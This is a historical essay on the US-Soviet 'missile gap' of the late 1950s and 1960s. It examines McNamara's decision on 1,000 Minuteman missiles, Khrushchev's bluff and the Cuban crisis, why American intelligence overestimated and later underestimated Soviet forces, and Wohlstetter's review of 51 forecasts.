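The American figures from 1961 on come from the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written in the autumn of 1961, so those for 1962 to 1965 are plans, not final counts. The 1965 total includes 50 Minuteman missiles on trains. The United States seems to have roughly kept to these plans at first. The American Prospect gives just over 200 American ICBMs for October 1962, between the planned totals for mid-1962 and mid-1963. The historian John Prados gave the 1960 figure at the JFK Library.

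The Soviet launcher numbers up to 1963 come from Parkinson and Potter. The other Soviet figures for 1963 to 1965 come from the agencies' estimate of October 1963, published by the State Department. The estimate's 1963 bomber and submarine counts are for October, and its figures for 1964 and 1965 are forecasts. The Soviet submarines carried only two or three missiles each and had to surface to fire them. The missiles had a range of about 350 nautical miles.

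Even these columns understate the American lead in 1961, because SAC also had 1,125 B-47 medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union by refuelling in flight. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads at that time against about 300 Soviet ones, and that the American total had fallen to about 4,800 by the late 1960s. The build-up was therefore partly a replacement of old bombers by missiles. While the total fell, the part of the force that was ready to fire at short notice grew. McNamara's 1961 plan was to triple the number of weapons on alert in six years, from 1,390 to 4,180.

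### How McNamara arrived at 1,000

In the autumn of 1961 McNamara proposed 900 Minutemen in silos and 100 on trains by the middle of 1967. The Air Force wanted 2,600 by the same date. He argued that the larger force would cost about $10 billion more over five years and destroy very little extra.

McNamara's staff had calculated what his force and the Air Force's larger one could each do after a well-planned Soviet attack. On middling assumptions for 1967, either would destroy 79% of the industrial floor space in the 170 largest Soviet cities, so the extra missiles added nothing against cities. The case against them was less clear for military targets than McNamara made it sound. On his pessimistic assumptions, his force would destroy 43% of the unprotected Soviet ICBM sites and the Air Force's would destroy 97%.

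This mattered because he rejected "minimum deterrence", a force that could only destroy cities. He thought deterrence might fail, and that the United States should then be able to strike the bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had not yet used. Striking those forces requires more weapons as the other side builds more. The target list came from a June 1961 study, made before the estimates fell. For 1967 it allowed for 50 to 200 unprotected ICBM sites with two missiles each and 400 to 1,100 silos with one each, or 500 to 1,500 Soviet ICBMs in total. The calculation therefore still used numbers as large as those in the abandoned forecasts, but for a few years later.

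In November 1961, Kennedy received his advisers' comments on McNamara's proposed force in a paper filed as *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*. The advisers agreed that McNamara had proved the force proposed by the Air Force unnecessary, but most thought the same analysis showed that his own was also too big, "particularly when the more recent intelligence estimates are taken into account". They asked why the country needed 41 Polaris submarines to threaten 200 Soviet cities when the 29 it had already committed to could threaten about 150. They also asked whether a large American force might provoke a Soviet build-up that would not otherwise happen, and admitted that nobody could answer this with confidence.

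A year later, Kennedy still doubted the need for so many missiles. "I don't see quite why we're building as many as we're building", he said at a budget meeting on 5 December 1962, according to the transcript in the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget*. He reasoned that the missiles were no use for a first strike, since some Soviet weapons would survive it, and that the United States already had plenty to deter a Soviet one. Timothy Naftali suggested at the JFK Library that Kennedy asked for the history of the missile gap that winter to help him argue for a smaller Minuteman force. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but Kennedy did not give this reason on the tape.

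He did not get the smaller force. On 27 November 1963, five days after Kennedy's death, McNamara turned down a Budget Bureau proposal to reduce the number of Minutemen and agreed to let the new president decide (Keeny 1963, *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963*). In *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, his programme for 1967 to 1971, McNamara called 1,000 Minutemen the "previously approved level".

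### Why not fewer?

McNamara explained to WGBH that a missile took five to seven years from order to deployment, so he had to guess at the Soviet force of the late 1960s. To be cautious, he based his number of Minutemen on what he called the "most probable worst case", a Soviet force larger than the likeliest one but still plausible. Carl Kaysen of the White House staff thought that about 400 Minutemen would be enough, and McNamara conceded that Kaysen "may well have been right". But he thought Kaysen had planned for the likeliest case, and that a Secretary of Defense could not take that risk.

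His 1961 memorandum only weakly supports ordering 400 more missiles as a hedge against a later Soviet build-up. He wrote that once the Minuteman factories could produce more than 60 missiles a month, it would take about 26 months to put a new missile in a silo. If the Soviet Union began a much larger programme, he was confident of finding out in time to respond. Soviet ICBM complexes took nearly as long to build, and satellites could now photograph the work. Spare factory capacity was therefore a fairly good hedge by itself. Relying on it would have left the United States at most a few months behind, with its bombers and submarines to cover the interval.

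Fred Kaplan explains the size of the Minuteman force as the result of bargaining. In his account at the JFK Library, the White House wanted 600 missiles, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 2,000 and SAC wanted 10,000. Kennedy asked McNamara why he had chosen 1,000, and McNamara answered, "That's all I can get the Chiefs down to." McNamara was also cancelling other weapons the services wanted and subjecting their requests to a kind of analysis they had never faced, so he had little goodwill left to draw on. Other accounts give different figures for the military requests, but all are far above 1,000, and McNamara confirmed SAC's 10,000.

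The Chiefs disagreed among themselves, though. For the 1963 budget, the Air Force asked for 600 more Minutemen in silos, while the Army and the Navy initially recommended 100, the same as McNamara. His main opponents were the Air Force and its supporters in Congress, who, he recalled, constantly pushed him to buy more. Kennedy had done much to convince the public that it needed more missiles to be secure, and the November memorandum warned that the administration would have to work hard to change the public's belief that security required "ever-increasing" missile forces.

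The Air Force also wanted missiles for a first-strike force. McNamara told WGBH that in 1962 the Air Force had asked him in writing for missiles as part of a force that could destroy so much of the Soviet arsenal that the United States could bear the retaliation. He told Kennedy that no number of missiles would achieve this and that the country should not try. The American Prospect suggests that the dispute over numbers may really have been about whether to attack the Soviet Union in late 1963. It relies on notes of a July 1961 briefing to Kennedy that assumed "a surprise attack in late 1963", but the notes do not identify the attacker. The wish for a first strike helps explain why the Air Force asked for so many missiles, but not why McNamara bought 1,000.

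The momentum of earlier decisions probably accounts for more of the total than any of these arguments. The first 600 missiles were on order before the September estimate, and cancelling them would have meant telling Congress that the new administration was cutting the weapon it had promised to speed up. McNamara's proposal to add about 100 a year already counted as a slowdown. Bargaining seems to me the best explanation for the last 400, because the president, his staff and McNamara's own figures all pointed to a lower number.

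### Two admissions in 1967

In March 1967 President Lyndon Johnson, who had asked not to be quoted, told an audience in Nashville that satellite photography alone had been worth ten times the cost of the space programme. He said the photographs had shown how many missiles the Soviet Union had, that the earlier guesses had been far too high, and that "we were building things we didn't need to build."

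McNamara said much the same in a public speech in San Francisco that September. He explained that in 1961 the Soviet Union had few ICBMs and he had no evidence that it planned to build many more, but it could have done so. Since he could not be sure, he had insured against this with a large American build-up. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, but he still thought the decision had been justified by what he knew at the time.

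In the same speech, *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) said that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, and that the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. He later told WGBH that he had set the level of damage needed for deterrence far above what Soviet leaders would have accepted.

Both men had a case to make. Johnson was praising an expensive space programme, and McNamara was arguing against a large missile defence system, which was easier if he could show that each side's precautions drove the other's. But they were also admitting to waste in programmes they had run or supported, which makes them more believable. McNamara's appeal to missing information is weak, because by November 1961 he had a fairly accurate count of the Soviet missiles. He did not know Soviet plans for 1967, which no satellite could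 have photographed.

### What was worth buying anyway

Some of the spending made nuclear war less likely whatever the Soviet numbers were. Bombers crowded onto 60 open airfields are dangerous even when the enemy has few missiles, because their commanders may feel they must use them quickly or lose them. Commanders can wait longer to use missiles in silos or submarines at sea, which are harder to destroy in a first strike. Greg Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association, accepts that the alarm of 1957 to 1959 led in part to a necessary and overdue adjustment.

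McNamara applied this reasoning to the Soviet Union too. When the columnist Stewart Alsop told him that the Soviet Union was starting to protect its missile sites, he replied, "thank God". Senator Everett Dirksen demanded his resignation. McNamara explained to WGBH that Soviet leaders with 300 exposed warheads facing 6,000 American ones might be tempted to fire first in a crisis.

This is a good argument for Polaris and for choosing silos over open launch pads, but a weak one for building so many submarines and silos. Twenty-nine submarines would have been as hard to find as 41, and 600 silos would have been a difficult target for the Soviet force of the early 1960s.

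### Gilpatric calls the bluff

Khrushchev had deliberately let the Americans exaggerate his strength. When his son asked why, he answered that the number of missiles "wasn't so important" as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. The bluff depended on the United States not knowing his actual strength. In the autumn of 1961, while Khrushchev was pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin, Kennedy's administration decided to tell him that it knew the truth.

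The Kennedy administration chose Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, to speak to a meeting of businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October 1961. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts and reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text. Gilpatric listed 600 heavy bombers, many more medium ones, and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons of all kinds. He said that after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could still strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in the attack. A Soviet move that led to nuclear war would be "an act of self-destruction". The extracts give no figure for Soviet missiles, but he could not have made that comparison unless he believed there were very few.

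The Kennedys could have used their private channel to Khrushchev instead, but Naftali found no sign that anyone in the administration suggested this. At the JFK Library, he and Prados disagreed about whether it would have helped. Prados thought that a quiet approach combined with arms control might have worked, but that Kennedy was not ready for it until after the Cuban crisis. Naftali answered that Kennedy had already offered Khrushchev better terms for a nuclear test ban in private than in public, and that Khrushchev had refused them because he wanted a settlement on Berlin.

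### From the speech to Cuba

In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Naftali, who has worked on the Soviet records, connects this decision to the failure of Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet strength. According to Naftali, Khrushchev told the Presidium, the Soviet leadership's inner committee, that the Americans were now going to play the "position of strength" game that he had been playing himself. He responded by trying to frighten the United States with pressure all over the world.

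The missile numbers make this plausible. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962, and construction stopped during that summer and autumn, mainly for technical reasons, according to the State Department's text of the 1963 estimate. But the Soviet Union also had hundreds of medium-range missiles, which could reach most of the United States from Cuba. It planned to install about 40 launchers there, which would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles able to hit American territory, at a small fraction of the cost of new ICBMs.

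Khrushchev had other reasons for putting missiles in Cuba. The United States had backed an invasion of the island in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow its government, and American missiles of similar range stood in Turkey. He had also been aggressive well before Gilpatric spoke. By Naftali's own account, Khrushchev had decided to threaten Kennedy over Berlin before they met in Vienna in June 1961. So there is strong evidence that Soviet weakness helped to produce the Cuban plan, but weaker evidence that the speech did. Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. The speech ended his hope of hiding that weakness until his new missiles were ready, but a private message would have done the same.

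The missile gap contributed to the crisis less directly. American fear had made Khrushchev's bluff seem to work, which encouraged him to rely on it. That fear had also helped bring about the American programmes that left him further behind. Naftali believes Khrushchev never understood that his bluffing was worsening the balance for him.

### Did American superiority drive the Soviet build-up?

McNamara said in 1967 that the American decisions of 1961 must have affected Soviet plans, and he called the general pattern an "action-reaction phenomenon". The University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release* (1967) summarises his argument that if the United States built a heavy missile defence system, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel it out.

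The first wave of Soviet ICBMs does not fit this pattern well. By October 1963 the agencies had found 18 complexes with about 220 launchers finished or under construction, and the Soviet Union had started work on all 18 before December 1961. It must have planned most of them before Gilpatric's speech and McNamara's proposal for 1,000 Minutemen. The agencies also saw no Soviet attempt to match American numbers. They thought the Soviet Union was willing to accept a small and vulnerable intercontinental force for a long time.

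That judgement was soon out of date, because Soviet missile construction sped up in the middle of the decade. A newspaper report in the CIA's files, *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, describes McNamara giving up his usual promise that an American lead of three or four to one would last. The humiliation in Cuba, the American lead and the arrival of new leaders after Khrushchev's fall in 1964 are all likely reasons for the faster construction. But the Soviet Union kept building after the American force had stopped at 1,000 Minutemen, which would not be expected if it were simply reacting to American numbers. Kaplan thinks the American build-up may have spurred the Soviet one, but acknowledges that others believe the Soviet build-up would have happened anyway.

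American superiority very probably gave Soviet leaders a reason to build up their own forces, but it is much harder to show that the extra American missiles built because of the missile gap did so. With 600 Minutemen instead of 1,000, the United States would still have had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union in 1964, and far more heavy bombers. A Soviet government determined to catch up would have had almost as far to go.

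## Did the surprises cause the overestimates?

American forecasts of Soviet forces jumped twice in the 1950s, each time within months of a Soviet surprise. The heavy bomber forecast rose after the Moscow air displays of 1955, and the ICBM forecast after the missile tests and satellite launches of 1957. The surprises may therefore have caused the overestimates.

The idea is that when a rival's weapon appears earlier than expected, forecasters stop trusting the assumptions behind their cautious forecast, and so make the next one too high.

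It is reasonable to raise a forecast after a surprise, because a weapon that arrives early is evidence that the rival's engineers are better than expected. Overcorrection means raising it further than the new evidence justifies. In both gaps the surprises were mostly about timing, but the worst errors were about quantity. A flying prototype shows that engineers can build the weapon, but it is much weaker evidence of how many the government will buy.

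### What the estimators remembered

The best direct evidence comes from Howard Stoertz, who helped to write the missile estimates. In his 1968 paper for the CIA, he argued that the National Intelligence Estimates had contributed to the missile-gap crisis but had not caused it. He blamed the Soviet "surge in ICBM development and space flight" that began in the summer of 1957, which had influenced estimators, policymakers, legislators and the public. He also blamed public comparisons between estimated Soviet forces and planned American ones. Speaking to WGBH about his own office, he said the tests and the Sputniks together "caused us to early up the dates" at which the Soviet Union could have missiles in service.

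Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, found in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the estimates issued from October 1954 to March 1957 all put the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. He calls the change in the estimates at the end of 1957 a "somewhat panicked reaction" to Sputnik and the first ICBM test.

This is good evidence that the launches changed the forecast dates, but weaker evidence about everything else, because Stoertz wrote eleven years later and spoke to WGBH almost thirty years later. His explanation also makes the estimators look better, since it presents them as one of many groups that the launches impressed.

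Garthoff's finding is also a problem for the overcorrection idea, because if the old date was about right, the agencies had no underestimate to correct. Even Sputnik had surprised them less than it surprised the public. In 1957, then, the agencies gave up a good forecast because events had made it look like an underestimate. The bomber case is mixed, because in 1954 the agencies had been wrong about how Soviet designers would develop a modern jet bomber but about right on how many the Soviet Union would have. After the displays of 1955, they abandoned both judgments.

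The clearest case of an underestimate followed by an overestimate came earlier, with the atomic bomb. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, nearly four years before the date the agencies thought most probable. By April 1950 they were forecasting 200 Soviet bombs by mid-1954, a figure Garthoff calls somewhat inflated, and in November they raised the forecast to 245. In August 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union already had 25 bombs, though the country had no stockpile of ready weapons. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, may explain some of the alarm in the later papers, but it cannot explain the April forecast.

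### Two ways to raise a forecast

A surprise can change what forecasters believe or what they choose to report. Suppose an analyst's central forecast is 50 missiles. After a surprise, the analyst may think 150 is more likely. Or the analyst may still think the force is as likely to be below 50 as above it, but report a higher number because the forecast is less certain and an underestimate now seems worse than an overestimate.

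Garthoff describes this second habit, hedging, as common among intelligence professionals. They thought that underestimating the most threatening case could bring "disaster and defeat", while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. Nobody directly asked whether American policy should prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. That was a decision for policymakers, but analysts sometimes made it for them by leaning towards the worst plausible case.

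Suppose, using invented numbers, that each missile of underestimate does nine times as much harm as each missile of overestimate. Let *F* be the probability that the true force is no larger than the reported number. Adding one missile to the report does one unit of harm with probability *F* and prevents nine units with probability 1 − *F*. The analyst should therefore raise the number until *F* = 9(1 − *F*), which gives *F* = 0.9. The best single number to report is the 90th percentile, which the true force has a 10% chance of exceeding.

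The more uncertain the analyst is, the further the 90th percentile lies above the central forecast. If the forecast is lognormal, the true number is as likely to be more than double the central figure as less than half of it. The forecast's width is measured by the log-spread *s*, the standard deviation of the number's natural logarithm. With a central forecast of 50, the 90th percentile is 50 × *e*^(1.28*s*). If *s* is 0.5, that is about 95, and the true number has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 30 and 82. If *s* is 1.0, the 90th percentile is about 180, and the two-thirds range runs from 18 to 136.

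| Harm from an underestimate, compared with an equal overestimate | Best report if log-spread is 0.5 | Best report if log-spread is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 50 |
| 3 times as great | 70 | 98 |
| 9 times as great | 95 | 180 |
| 19 times as great | 114 | 259 |

If an analyst considers an underestimate nine times as harmful as an overestimate, a surprise that only makes the analyst less certain nearly doubles the reported figure, even though the central forecast is still 50 missiles. The effect is larger if the surprise also makes an underestimate seem more harmful. When the ratio rises from three to one to nine to one, and the analyst goes from little doubt to a lot, the reported figure rises from 70 missiles to 180.

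Hedging alone could turn a central forecast of 50 missiles into a report of 500, but only with a log-spread of about 1.8, which means a one-in-ten chance of fewer than five missiles and a one-in-ten chance of more than 500. That much doubt would not have been absurd in December 1957 for people who had not seen a single launch site, but there is no sign that the agencies reasoned this way.

An estimate that includes a safety margin does little harm if its readers know the margin is there. But a military planner who takes 95 as the central forecast and adds the same margin again will prepare for 180. Nobody had settled whether analysts or planners should add the margin, so both could.

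After the surprise of 1957, the analysts moved their range of dates from 1960 to 1961 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, so the new range ended before the old one began. This suggests that the surprise changed their beliefs about the dates. If it had only made them less certain, they would have widened the old range to something like 1958 to 1961.

Hedging probably had more influence on the missile numbers. By the end of 1957, the Soviet bomber programme had repeatedly fallen short of the estimators' forecasts, and the Soviet ICBM had flown. If the estimators had reacted equally to overestimates and underestimates, their bomber errors should have made them cautious about forecasting another large force. They gave more weight to the ICBM, as one would expect if they feared an underestimate more. Politicians felt the same way. Kennedy, in a remark quoted at the JFK Library, said that in an age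 of uncertainty "I want us to err on the side of security."

The fear of underestimating Soviet strength was older than either gap. American military planners were already leaning towards the safe side in July 1949, a month before the Soviet atomic test, yet the forecast they were using put the bomb years too late. Caution does not produce an overestimate when analysts are confident in a forecast that is too low, but a surprise can destroy that confidence.

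The analysts may also have been wrong to think that overestimates did little harm. Garthoff points out that they treated Soviet plans as fixed and almost never considered that the weapons America bought in response to their estimates might affect what the Soviet Union built. If an overestimate can enlarge the real threat, its harm is closer to that of an underestimate. If the two errors are equally harmful, the analyst should report 50 no matter how uncertain the estimate is.

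### Errors that did not follow a surprise

If surprises produce overestimates, forecasts that did not follow a surprise should be less likely to be too high. Garthoff lists many other mistakes in the estimates of this period. The table gives his judgment of the direction of eight errors. He does not say what prompted most of them, so the middle column is an interpretation.

| Forecast | Earlier surprise about the same kind of weapon | Error |
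|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1950 | Atomic test of 1949 | Too high |
| Bomb-grade uranium, mid-1950s | Tests of 1949 and 1953 | Too low |
| Heavy bombers, 1955–57 | Bison displays | Too high |
| ICBMs, 1957–61 | ICBM test and Sputnik | Too high |
| Tanker aircraft, 1954–57 | None known | Too high |
| Aircraft carriers, 1954–56 | None known | Too high |
| Medium bombers, 1954–57 | None known | Too low |
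| Medium-range missiles, 1959–61 | None known | Too low |

Three of the four forecasts that followed a surprise were too high, compared with two of the four that did not follow one. This fits the overcorrection idea, but eight cases are too few to prove it, and a different selection from Garthoff's list would change the count.

The uranium case does not fit well with the idea that the surprises caused the overestimates. Doubts about Soviet ore had misled the analysts before 1949, and after two nuclear surprises they were still underestimating how much uranium the Soviet Union could get and how much of it Soviet plants were turning into bomb material.

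No surprise can explain the overestimate of Soviet tankers, the aircraft that refuel bombers in flight. In 1954 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 850 of them by 1959, although its air force had no experience of refuelling in the air. The Soviet Union eventually acquired about 70.

Estimates can go from too low to too high without anyone overcorrecting, as American estimates of Soviet military manpower did. The true figure rose to nearly six million in 1952–53 and fell to around four million by the late 1950s. Through the early and middle 1950s, the American estimates stayed between 4 and 4.5 million. They hardly moved, but they went from too low to somewhat too high because the true figure fell.

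### Testing the rival explanations

The forecasts for medium-range weapons are the best available control for the long-range forecasts. The same agencies made them in the same years, and the Soviet Union kept these weapons secret too, but the agencies guessed too low. Through 1960 they expected the medium-range missile force to stop at 250 launchers. In September 1961 they had a sound count of the existing launchers and raised the forecast to between 350 and 450, but the Soviet Union eventually deployed 709. They had also expected Soviet medium jet bombers to level off at about 700, but by 1960 there were more than twice as many. Any explanation that would make analysts overestimate all Soviet forces must therefore be incomplete.

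Service budgets are the most popular rival explanation. They fit the order of the 1960 forecasts very well, since the Air Force's was the highest and the Army's and Navy's were the lowest. But even the Army and Navy, which had reason to want a small Soviet missile force, forecast about 50 launchers for mid-1961, when there were four. They had also accepted the figure of 500 in 1957. The CIA had no missile program of its own to fund, yet its director's forecast for mid-1963 was more than four times too high. Budgets can explain why the agencies disagreed, and perhaps why the Air Force changed its mind so slowly, but not why all their estimates were too high.

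In *US Intelligence and the Soviet Strategic Threat*, the historian Lawrence Freedman warns against explaining policy entirely as bargaining between vested interests, because this leaves little room for the advice of independent specialists. The missile gap supports his view. Stoertz, who knew some of the Air Force officers fairly well, thought most of them believed their own analysis. He said an officer from SAC had a professional conviction that a large intercontinental force was "a sensible thing for a big country to do".

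Soviet deception made both gaps worse. John Prados told the JFK Library audience that Soviet intelligence had recruited William Whalen, an American Army colonel with access to the National Intelligence Estimates, so Khrushchev could find out what the Americans believed while he was bluffing them. But the missile forecast changed in 1957 because the Soviets really had flown an ICBM and put satellites in orbit. Khrushchev claimed mass production more than a year after the agencies had written down the figure of 500. He had also boasted about his shorter-range rockets during the Suez crisis, yet the agencies forecast too few of them.

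The analysts also did not simply believe what Khrushchev told them. In January 1960 he said that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men, about 700,000 fewer than the current American estimate. Some people at the CIA thought he might be right, but when the American services reviewed their figures, their new total was even higher. The CIA then made them justify it in detail, which they often could not do, and the agencies finally agreed that Khrushchev's number was substantially correct. Intelligence officers had found his false statement about missiles easier to accept, probably because it agreed with what they already expected.

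Another possibility is that the analysts used the United States as their model. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) quotes Freedman's finding that analysts often used "the American analogue" to settle ambiguous points, and argues that forecasts of 500 missiles a year were based on what American industry could do. Air Force analysts did the same with bombers when they applied a learning curve from American aircraft companies to a factory in Moscow. Using the United States as a model would also explain the tanker forecast, because SAC depended on refuelling in the air.

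This explanation is less convincing for the ICBM, because in 1957 the United States had not yet deployed one, so analysts had no American example to go by. According to a chapter by Fred Kaplan reprinted in Bird and Bird, the United States was scheduled to have only 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. An analyst who had expected the Soviet Union to do the same would have been much closer to the truth. In 1960, the CIA's comparison with American missile construction helped undermine the high forecasts.

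The analysts did project American priorities onto the Soviet Union. They thought of Europe and Asia as peripheral, because the weapons that mattered most to Americans were those that could reach the United States. Garthoff writes that Soviet leaders saw American and NATO nuclear forces close to their own borders. In 1963 the agencies still admitted that they had difficulty understanding why the Soviet Union gave such priority to weapons for nearby targets, and they suggested that Soviet strategic thinking was lagging. This explanation passes the medium-range test better than any other, because an analyst who believes that Soviet planners care mainly about attacking the United States will expect too many intercontinental weapons and too few of the rest.

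American weaknesses affected the forecasts in a similar way. An academic reviewer of Freedman's book, *U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Strategic Threat*, credits it with helping to explain why honest, hard-working analysts disagree. The threat they perceive depends partly on Western vulnerabilities and strategies. Once analysts had worked out how many missiles would destroy SAC's crowded airfields, they could easily suppose that Soviet planners wanted that many.

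Beliefs about Soviet aims could also make good evidence hard to accept. Kaplan told the JFK Library audience that CIA analysts found it hard to believe the Soviet Union had only a dozen missiles, because so few could not threaten the United States with a disarming first strike. They had been able to explain the shortage of bombers by saying that the Soviet Union was building missiles instead, but accepting a shortage of missiles would mean reconsidering what it wanted. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), treats fitting ambiguous evidence into existing beliefs as a general human tendency.

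Soviet records opened since then show leaders occupied with domestic problems. Timothy Naftali described them discussing whether apartment blocks should have five floors or six, and worrying that balconies would collapse under the crowds watching the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin drive past. At the end of 1959, Naftali said, Khrushchev decided to spend more on consumers, cut conventional forces and rely on missiles that would take years to develop. Khrushchev accepted that the Soviet Union would be behind the United States for a while, and he chose to hide it.

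Yet a milder view of Soviet aims did not make the agencies' missile forecast accurate. In February 1960, over an Air Force dissent, they dropped their judgment that the Soviet Union wanted clear military superiority if it could get it. On the same day they approved a missile forecast that was still far too high. They still assumed that a country with a working ICBM would deploy it in large numbers.

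Prados said that an observer can count the trains running on Boston's transit system today but cannot know how its managers will decide to replace them in ten years. According to Kirkus Reviews, his book *The Soviet Estimate* similarly concludes that even excellent reports of what a state can do are not evidence of what it intends, which analysts have to infer. Some guessing about Soviet aims was therefore unavoidable, but that does not explain why the American guesses about intercontinental weapons were so often too high.

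The last rival explanation is that analysts read a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. This explains well how the missile forecast survived from 1958 to 1961, as tests slowed and searches failed to find launch sites. "Negative evidence is hard to deal with," Stoertz told WGBH, "'cause you never know what it means." Naftali described a cruder version of the argument: the Soviets hate us, they will work day and night to build missiles, and nobody can prove that they can't. But an undetected force could just as well contain 50 missiles as 5,000, so this habit cannot explain why analysts forecast the number they did. They also applied it selectively. In 1956 they thought the Soviet Union had probably fielded medium-range missiles that they had not found, yet they still went on to forecast too few.

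None of these rival explanations accounts for the timing of the two jumps, because steady conditions cannot by themselves explain a sudden change. The Air Force already wanted more bombers in 1954, when the agencies forecast about 100 Soviet ones. The Soviet Union was as secretive in March 1957 as in December, and American officials already feared its aims. But a new Soviet weapon had appeared before each jump, and Stoertz's account of the missile dates supports the obvious inference that this set off the revision.

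But the surprise did not determine how much the forecast changed. British intelligence knew about the same Soviet launches but started from different assumptions, and it forecast the ICBM force more accurately. In Washington, the surprises removed the analysts' reasons for expecting a slow Soviet programme. The analysts then relied mainly on their beliefs about what the Soviet Union wanted, and about what they would have needed to attack the United States if they had been in its position.

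## 1962–2004: whether later estimates swung the same way

After the missile gap collapsed in September 1961, American forecasts of Soviet missiles were too low for about a decade. The errors were small at first and grew over time, so they are hard to explain as an overcorrection for the earlier overestimates.

### Fifty-one forecasts

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, the RAND strategist who had warned about SAC's exposed bases, published a systematic comparison of American forecasts with later Soviet forces. He restated the method and results in a 1976 essay, which Zarate and Sokolski (2009) reprint in *Nuclear Heuristics*. He was attacking a popular theory of the arms race, in which the United States habitually overestimated Soviet forces, armed itself against the exaggerated threat and so provoked a real one.

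Every year the Secretary of Defense gave Congress a statement on forces and budgets, with forecasts of Soviet weapons several years ahead. Wohlstetter collected all the long-range forecasts of missiles and bombers that he could find in the statements from 1962 to 1972. He compared the 51 forecasts whose target dates had passed by mid-1972 with what the Soviet Union had deployed.

Most of the forecasts gave a range. The low end was never above the real number, the middle was above it only twice, and the high end reached it only nine times. For ICBMs, the high end reached the real number in two of 11 forecasts, both from the first years. For submarine missiles, the middle of the range was about three-quarters of the real number. Bomber forecasts were too low because officials repeatedly expected the Soviet Union to retire old aircraft that it kept.

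Michael Nacht, one of Wohlstetter's critics, thought the ICBM forecasts had improved over time, because the predicted totals came closer to the real ones. Wohlstetter answered with the example of a forecaster who expects a rival to add ten missiles every year, when the rival actually adds 100. In the first year, the forecast is a tenth of the true total. In the tenth year, with 900 missiles already in place, the forecaster predicts 910 and the true total is 1,000. The forecast now looks 91% right, although the forecaster still misses 90 of the 100 missiles added each year.

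Wohlstetter therefore excluded launchers that the Soviet Union had already finished or begun when each forecast was made. On this measure, the typical forecast was about a third of what the Soviet Union went on to build, and the ratio fell by about eight percentage points a year.

The CIA's own history, *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, also finds that the agency generally underestimated Soviet forces, but that its short-range forecasts were better than its long-range ones. The CIA's historians add that the agencies underestimated the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as much as they had overestimated it in the 1950s, though the later error was a far smaller share of the force.

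Allen Dulles's 1960 forecast for mid-1963 was more than four times the real number of launchers, an excess of 309. In October 1963 the agencies expected 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1969. Garthoff gives 209 for the mid-1960s and about 1,450 for 1971, so if the force grew steadily, it had roughly 1,000 by mid-1969. On that assumption, the midpoint of the 1963 range was about 450 too low, a little under half the true total.

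### Objections to the count

Wohlstetter used the Secretary of Defense's statements rather than the National Intelligence Estimates. As Secretary, Robert McNamara had a reason to prefer low forecasts because he was resisting the services' requests for more weapons. In January 1964 he warned Congress that "we have consistently overestimated Soviet ICBM strength", and cited three forecasts from the missile-gap years as proof. He then gave a forecast for 1967 whose midpoint was 120 launchers too low.

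Wohlstetter chose the statements because they were official, regular and precise enough to test, and because McNamara used them to justify his budget. He also checked the ICBM figures against the agencies' joint forecasts and the Air Force's. The Air Force's forecasts were still much too high at first, but by the autumn of 1964 even the top of its range was too low for the later years. In 1967 it accepted the joint forecast, with one condition about warheads. The Air Force had the most to gain from a high number, so McNamara's preferences cannot be the whole explanation for the low forecasts.

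A second problem is that the same officials were forecasting the same few programmes year after year, so the 51 forecasts are weaker evidence than 51 independent ones would be. If each forecast were a separate coin toss, the chance that no more than two midpoints would be too high is less than one in a trillion. But if the officials made one mistake about ICBMs, one about submarine missiles and one about bombers, and then repeated each of them, the result is closer to three coin tosses, and the chance that all three would come out low is one in eight.

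The result also depends on which years and weapons are counted. Wohlstetter started his count with 1962, just after the most famous overestimate had ended. A critic in The New York Review of Books replied that the history of the past twenty years showed "quite the reverse" of what he claimed. The critic was wrong about long-range missiles in the 1960s, for which the CIA's historians also found underestimates. But Wohlstetter counted only offensive weapons. In the same decade, American planners expected the Soviet Union to build a much larger missile defence than it did, and they cut that projection sharply between 1966 and 1969. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than "the United States underestimated Soviet forces".

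Low forecasts did not necessarily leave the United States unprepared, because McNamara was planning against a larger Soviet force than the one he presented to Congress. The Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X*, a draft memorandum to President Johnson of December 1966, reported that the Soviet Union was deploying protected ICBMs faster than the previous year's estimate had forecast, but not faster than the "higher than expected" case on which the American programme was based.

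### Caution, or a change in Moscow?

Wohlstetter thought the low forecasts were partly "very likely a reflex, over-correcting for the 'missile gap'", which had embarrassed the agencies in public. He did not think this could explain why the errors lasted so long and got worse. If embarrassment had been the main cause, the 1962 forecasts should have been the worst and later ones better, but the February 1962 forecast of 350 to 650 launchers by mid-1967 was among the best. McNamara did not mention the missile gap in his 1962 and 1963 statements. He brought it up only in 1964, when it served as an argument against the services in a budget dispute as well as a reason for caution.

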